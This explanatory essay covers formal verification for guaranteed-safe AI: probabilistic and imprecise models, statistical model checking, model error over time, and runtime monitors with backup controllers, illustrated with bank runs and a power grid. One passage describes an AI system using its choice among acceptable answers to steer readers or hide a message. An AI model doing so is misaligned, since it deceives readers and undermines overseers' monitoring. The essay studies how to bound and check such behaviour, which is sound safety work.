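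In a much narrower model, each depositor independently has a 5% chance of withdrawing everything. On average 50 units leave, with a standard deviation of about 7, and the probability that more than 150 leave is below 1 in 10³⁰.

Nearly all of that safety comes from assuming that depositors withdraw independently. Suppose that on one day in a hundred a rumour raises everyone's chance of withdrawing to 30%, and that on other days the chance is 4.75%. Each depositor still withdraws on about 5% of days. But when there is a rumour, depositors withdraw about 300 units, so the probability of a shortfall on any given day is about 1%.

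A verifier could keep each depositor's 5% chance of withdrawing and allow depositors to copy each other in any pattern. In the worst case, there is a 33% chance that 151 randomly chosen depositors withdraw together, and otherwise nobody does. Each depositor's chance of withdrawing is still 33% × 15.1%, or 5%. The chance of a shortfall can't be higher than 33%, because a shortfall takes at least 151 withdrawals and the average is only 50. This bound is sound, but it is too high for any bank to accept.

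The bank can instead change its own rules. If its software limits each depositor to withdrawing 0.1 unit a day, at most 100 units can leave today and at least 50 remain. This holds whatever the depositors believe and whoever they copy.

| What the model allows | What the verifier can prove about today |
|---|---|
| Anyone may withdraw everything | Nothing |
| Each depositor withdraws with probability 5%, in any pattern | The chance of a shortfall is at most 33% |
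| Each depositor withdraws with probability 5%, independently | The chance of a shortfall is below 1 in 10³⁰ |
| Nobody can withdraw more than 0.1 unit | There is no shortfall |

The last guarantee does not depend on a theory of rumours, but it covers only one day. If everyone takes the maximum, the bank starts the next day with 50 units and could face another 100 in withdrawals. To renew the guarantee, it would have to raise 50 units overnight or halve the limit. The limit also prevents a depositor from paying an urgent bill for a whole unit. If the specification gave people access to all their savings, the limit would violate it. Finally, the software has to enforce the limit on every route by which money can leave, including card payments, though engineers can check this far more easily than they can check a theory of panic.

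A similar constraint can limit an AI system's influence on the people who read its answers. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes proving that an answer is the only correct one. The system can then only give that answer or decline, which amounts to one bit of information. If it could choose among 1,024 acceptable answers, the choice could carry ten bits, which the system might use to steer the reader or hide a message. Requiring a unique answer suits a calculation better than financial advice, which has many acceptable wordings. Where a unique answer is impractical, the verifier could instead limit how many bits the choice can carry.

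### Combining known and unknown odds

A model of people usually needs to give probabilities for some things and only list the possibilities for others. The formal definition of a world model allows for both by using sets of distributions, an approach known as imprecise probability. *Imprecise Probabilistic Programming, Precisely* (2026) calls the usual kind of set, which is closed and convex, a credal set. Convex means that any weighted average of two distributions in the set is also in the set.

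Suppose the bank has no withdrawal limit and knows only that each depositor's chance of withdrawing is between 2% and 10%. If the depositors act independently, the probability of a shortfall is below 1 in 300,000 even in the worst case, where every depositor's chance is 10%. If the modeller also allows for a rumour with a probability between zero and 1%, the bound rises to about 1%. *Imprecise Probabilistic Programming, Precisely* presents a programming language that names each source of Knightian uncertainty and tracks which ones a result depends on. An auditor could use such a tool to see that the bank's guarantee depends on the assumption about rumours.

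Infra-Bayesianism extends this approach to agents that learn and plan. Such an agent calculates the lowest expected value that each action could have under its set of hypotheses, then chooses the action for which this value is highest (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026, *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*).

The complication is how to learn from new information. Suppose that 30 of a bank's 90 customers worry about its cash, and the other 60 worry about fees or fraud, in unknown proportions. A randomly chosen customer calls, and the bank can send one of two leaflets. The first covers cash and fees, and the second covers fraud and fees. The second has exactly a two-thirds chance of being useful, but the first could have a chance as low as one-third, so a cautious bank chooses the second.

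Before posting it, the bank learns that the caller is not worried about fees. Both leaflets cover fees, so this should not affect the choice. But if the bank updates each distribution in the usual way, the first leaflet's chance of being useful is at least one-third, while the second's could be zero, so the bank switches to the first. The infra-Bayesian rule prevents this by adding back the value each plan would have had if the caller had been worried about fees. The worst-case values are then one-third for the first leaflet and two-thirds for the second, as before, and the bank keeps to its plan.

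Aryal and colleagues built what they describe as the first proof-of-concept learning agent of this kind. In a test with Knightian uncertainty, it had lower worst-case regret (the gap between the best achievable reward and the reward it received) than conventional agents. The theory also allows for environments that respond to an agent's policy, as drivers do when they come to expect a self-driving car to be cautious. But the agent handles only problems with a finite number of outcomes and no state that carries over from one decision to the next. A society has a lot of such state, including everyone's savings and beliefs.

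### Proof by repeated simulation

If the modeller gives every behaviour a probability, the verifier could in principle calculate the exact chance of a disaster. *Statistical Model Checking of the Island Model* (2026), a study of a model of economic growth, explains that exact methods have to explore the model's possible states, and a large population has far too many to explore. Statistical model checking instead estimates the probability from repeated runs and calculates how far the estimate could be wrong.

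*Automated and Distributed Statistical Analysis of Economic Agent-Based Models* (Vandin, Giachini and colleagues, 2021) adapts a program called MultiVeStA to estimate the results of agent-based models to a chosen precision. An existing simulator needs to support only three commands: reset with a new random seed, advance one step, and report a quantity such as unemployment. The modeller chooses a confidence level and a maximum width for the confidence interval. The program then runs the simulation in blocks of 20 runs by default, and stops when the interval is narrow enough.

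Vandin and colleagues tried the method on a large macroeconomic model whose developers had used 100 runs and reported no confidence intervals. They required 97.5% confidence intervals on unemployment no wider than half a percentage point in each of the first 400 quarters, which took at most 378 runs. Using 20 processor cores at once cut the analysis from 15 days to about 16 hours. In another test, on a prediction market with a known mathematical solution, they found that an earlier simulation study had misjudged how long the market took to settle and so had wrongly described how many traders survived in the long run.

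This procedure suits averages such as unemployment, but it can mislead a verifier who is looking for rare disasters. The procedure calculates the width of the interval from the variation among runs. If a disaster has a 1% probability in each run, there is an 82% chance that the first 20 runs contain none. Those runs would show no variation, so the calculated width would be zero, and the procedure as published would stop and estimate the probability of a disaster as zero.

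Hoeffding's inequality avoids this problem because it doesn't rely on the observed variation. To estimate a probability to within ε with confidence 1 − α, it is enough to complete

n = ln(2/α) / (2ε²)

independent runs. For an error of at most 0.01 with 95% confidence, n is about 18,400. An estimate ten times as precise takes a hundred times as many runs.

An error of 0.01 is far too large for testing whether a disaster happens less than once in a million runs. About three million runs without a failure are enough to show this with 95% confidence. If each run fails with probability p, the chance that n runs are all safe is roughly e^(−pn), which falls to 5% when pn is about 3. A test designed to allow one failure needs about 4.7 million runs.

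One A100 at peak speed would take four weeks to complete 18,400 runs of the one-year, rule-based simulation of 300 million people. Three million runs would take over 12 years on one processor, or under a week on a thousand.

Language-model agents make this kind of analysis much slower. In *Towards Agentic Agent-based Models*, Blando, Guerrazzi and colleagues (2026) applied MultiVeStA to Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which agents move if too few of their neighbours belong to their own group. They replaced the rule of one agent, in a population of about 320, with a language model that read its neighbours' descriptions of themselves and counted how many were similar. Twenty runs took 8,917 seconds, compared with about 2 seconds when every agent followed the rule. At that speed, 18,400 runs would take about three months and three million would take over 40 years.

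The two versions gave statistically indistinguishable results. This is weak evidence that language-model agents can safely replace rules, because a single agent can hardly change the average and its task was to reproduce the original rule. Before the main test, the two smallest language models had miscounted neighbours or got stuck partway through an answer. Blando and colleagues conclude that modellers should treat such agents as fallible components and test them explicitly.

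Statistical model checking also works poorly when a model gives a set of possible behaviours without probabilities, because the simulator needs probabilities to draw a depositor's choice. If the modeller makes all the options equally likely and the depositors' choices independent, the runs will almost never include a coordinated panic. The modeller could instead test separate patterns of behaviour, but each added pattern raises the chance that at least one estimate is wrong. Being 95% confident in all the estimates for 100 patterns takes about 41,500 runs per pattern, or over four million in total, and the estimates don't cover any other pattern.

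These run counts support claims only about the model. If the simulated depositors cannot hear rumours, three million simulated years without a bank run are little evidence about real banks.

### Very large populations and populations of any size

Each run of the model takes longer as the population grows. Mean-field model checking avoids this by using the equations for an infinitely large population. Luca Bortolussi and Jane Hillston introduced one version, fluid model checking, in 2012. It follows a single individual and uses the equations to describe everybody else.

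A specification might require that each healthy resident of a large city have at most a 10% chance of infection in the next week. If the equations predict that 2% of the city will be infectious on average, and each resident has 0.4 risky contacts a day, each healthy resident's risk is 0.008 a day. The probability of infection over the week is then 1 − e^(−0.056), or about 5.4%, so the specification holds.

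The amount of computation depends on the number of states a person can be in, not the number of people. A model with eight states needs eight equations whether it covers a town or a continent. But 20 yes-or-no traits give each person more than a million possible states, so the method suits large populations of simple individuals. It also requires that people with the same traits be interchangeable and that their chances of changing state vary smoothly with the share of the population in each state. The basic results cover a fixed period. A guarantee for a particular city also needs a proven error bound, since a small error could reverse the verdict if the calculated risk were 9.9%. A rumour that reaches everyone at once is also a problem, because its effect doesn't average out in a larger population.

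Parameterised verification proves a property for every population size at once, with no approximation. The bank with the withdrawal limit is a simple example. If its cash is at least a tenth of its deposits and nobody can withdraw more than a tenth of their deposit today, then today's withdrawals cannot exceed its cash, whether it has 1,000 depositors or 100 million.

Proofs that depend on how people respond to each other are more fragile. Suppose everyone in a crowd can see everyone else, and each person joins a protest on seeing at least three protesters. If two people start, nobody else joins, however large the crowd is. But if just one person is willing to join after seeing two, that person becomes the third protester and everyone else follows. A verifier who assumed that everyone had the same threshold would have proved, wrongly for this crowd, that the protest could not spread.

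Krzysztof Apt and Dexter Kozen showed in 1986 that no algorithm can decide, for every kind of system, whether a property holds at all population sizes. Existing methods cover restricted families of systems, typically those with identical agents that have few states and interact in simple ways. Some of these families have a cutoff, a small population size at which a successful check proves that the property also holds for all larger populations. The proof then covers populations of any size, but each member has to be far simpler than a person.

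### When the model is wrong

Dalrymple and colleagues give the formula (1 − ε)ⁿ for the minimum probability that a guarantee holds for n days, where ε is the model's chance of error each day. If ε is 0.001, that minimum is 99.3% for a week but only about 69% for a year.

Even this calculation assumes that the chance of an error is at most 0.001 each day *given that the model has been right so far*. If the modeller knows only the overall chance of an error on each day, the errors might be spread so that no two ever occur in the same year. The lower bound on the chance of a year without errors is then 1 − 365 × 0.001, or 63.5%.

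Finding ε, the daily chance of an error, is much harder than using it. By the same reasoning as for simulated disasters, supporting a figure of 0.001 by observation takes about 3,000 days, or eight years, without an error. For a 99% chance of getting through a whole year without an error, ε would have to be about 1 in 36,000, and supporting that figure would take about 300 years of error-free observation. Both calculations also assume that the system stays the same throughout, which is true of the physics of a water tank but not of a society.

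Dalrymple and colleagues suggest deploying an AI system for a limited period, after which it shuts down or enters a safe mode unless the verifier approves it again. Each proof is easier because less can happen in a week than in a year. The safety benefit comes from using each week's data to correct the model before renewing the guarantee. Dividing the year into weeks does not make it safer on its own, since 52 weekly guarantees of 99.3% give about 69% for the whole year.

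*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) proposes making this correction continuous. In one example, a delivery robot that has trained mostly in a warehouse's main corridor finds a shortcut. Its world model predicts the shortcut is safe, but the robot has rarely been there and has never seen the forklifts that use it. Delgrange wants the verifier to mark such a route as uncertified until the robot has enough data. A similar check might have flagged the epidemic surrogates' wrong predictions under lockdown, because no training run had included a lockdown.

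Delgrange also draws on a cautious learning method that keeps a set of world models that are all consistent with the data. It accepts a new policy only if it is an improvement under every model in the set. The method needs a lot of data and does not yet scale to general environments. Delgrange's paper is a research agenda rather than a working system.

### Monitors and fallbacks

A runtime monitor needs a backup to hand control to, because switching a system off may itself be dangerous. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, whose controller cannot simply stop working while the car is moving.

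*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* describes black-box simplex, in which an advanced controller normally runs the system and a simpler one stands by. The verifier only has to prove that the simpler controller could still rescue the system after the next action, not that the advanced controller is safe indefinitely.

For example, a power grid might have batteries that can cover a gap of up to 400 megawatts between demand and power station output. Demand can rise by at most 80 megawatts a minute, and the backup controller needs a minute to raise output. The gap is now 100 megawatts, and the AI controller proposes cutting output by 50 to save fuel. The gap could then reach 230 megawatts in a minute, and 310 if the backup took over at that point and needed another minute to raise output. That is within the limit, so the verifier allows the cut. If the gap reaches 230 and the AI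 controller proposes another cut of 50, the same calculation gives 360 and then 440. The verifier rejects the cut, and the backup takes over while the batteries can still cover the gap.

The verifier only had to check two minutes ahead and needed no information about how the AI controller makes decisions, but it did need a sound limit on how fast demand can rise. If half the homes could switch on their kettles in the same second, the batteries might fail before the backup could act. The bank would have the same problem without its withdrawal limit, because depositors could take all the cash between two readings. A monitor therefore works best when combined with a limit on how quickly conditions can worsen.

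Ammann's plan for ARIA includes systems of this kind in fields such as energy and transport. Each has a main controller, a monitor and a backup, which the verifier certifies together as one system. Power grids suit the method because sensors measure their condition almost continuously, engineers know which states are safe, and the backup can act directly on supply.

A poll of public opinion takes days, has a margin of error, and can't show whether the AI system caused a change. Switching the system off does not remove the beliefs it has already spread. If a false rumour about a bank reaches 1,000 people and each believer convinces 0.8 others on average, about 5,000 people will eventually believe it. If each convinces 1.2 others, the rumour keeps growing, even with the system off, until it runs short of new listeners. By then some people may have acted on it, for example by selling their homes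 or voting.

The backup is also harder to verify. On a grid, the backup raises a power station's output, and the effect follows from physics. For a false belief, the obvious backup is a public correction, which people may ignore, distrust or take as confirmation that something is wrong. To prove the correction would work, a verifier would need a reliable model of how people respond to messages. If developers had such a model, they could have used it to check the original message.

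Developers can still limit the harm by showing a message to 1,000 people and waiting for the results before showing it to anyone else. This caps the number of people the system reaches directly, but not the number those 1,000 will tell.
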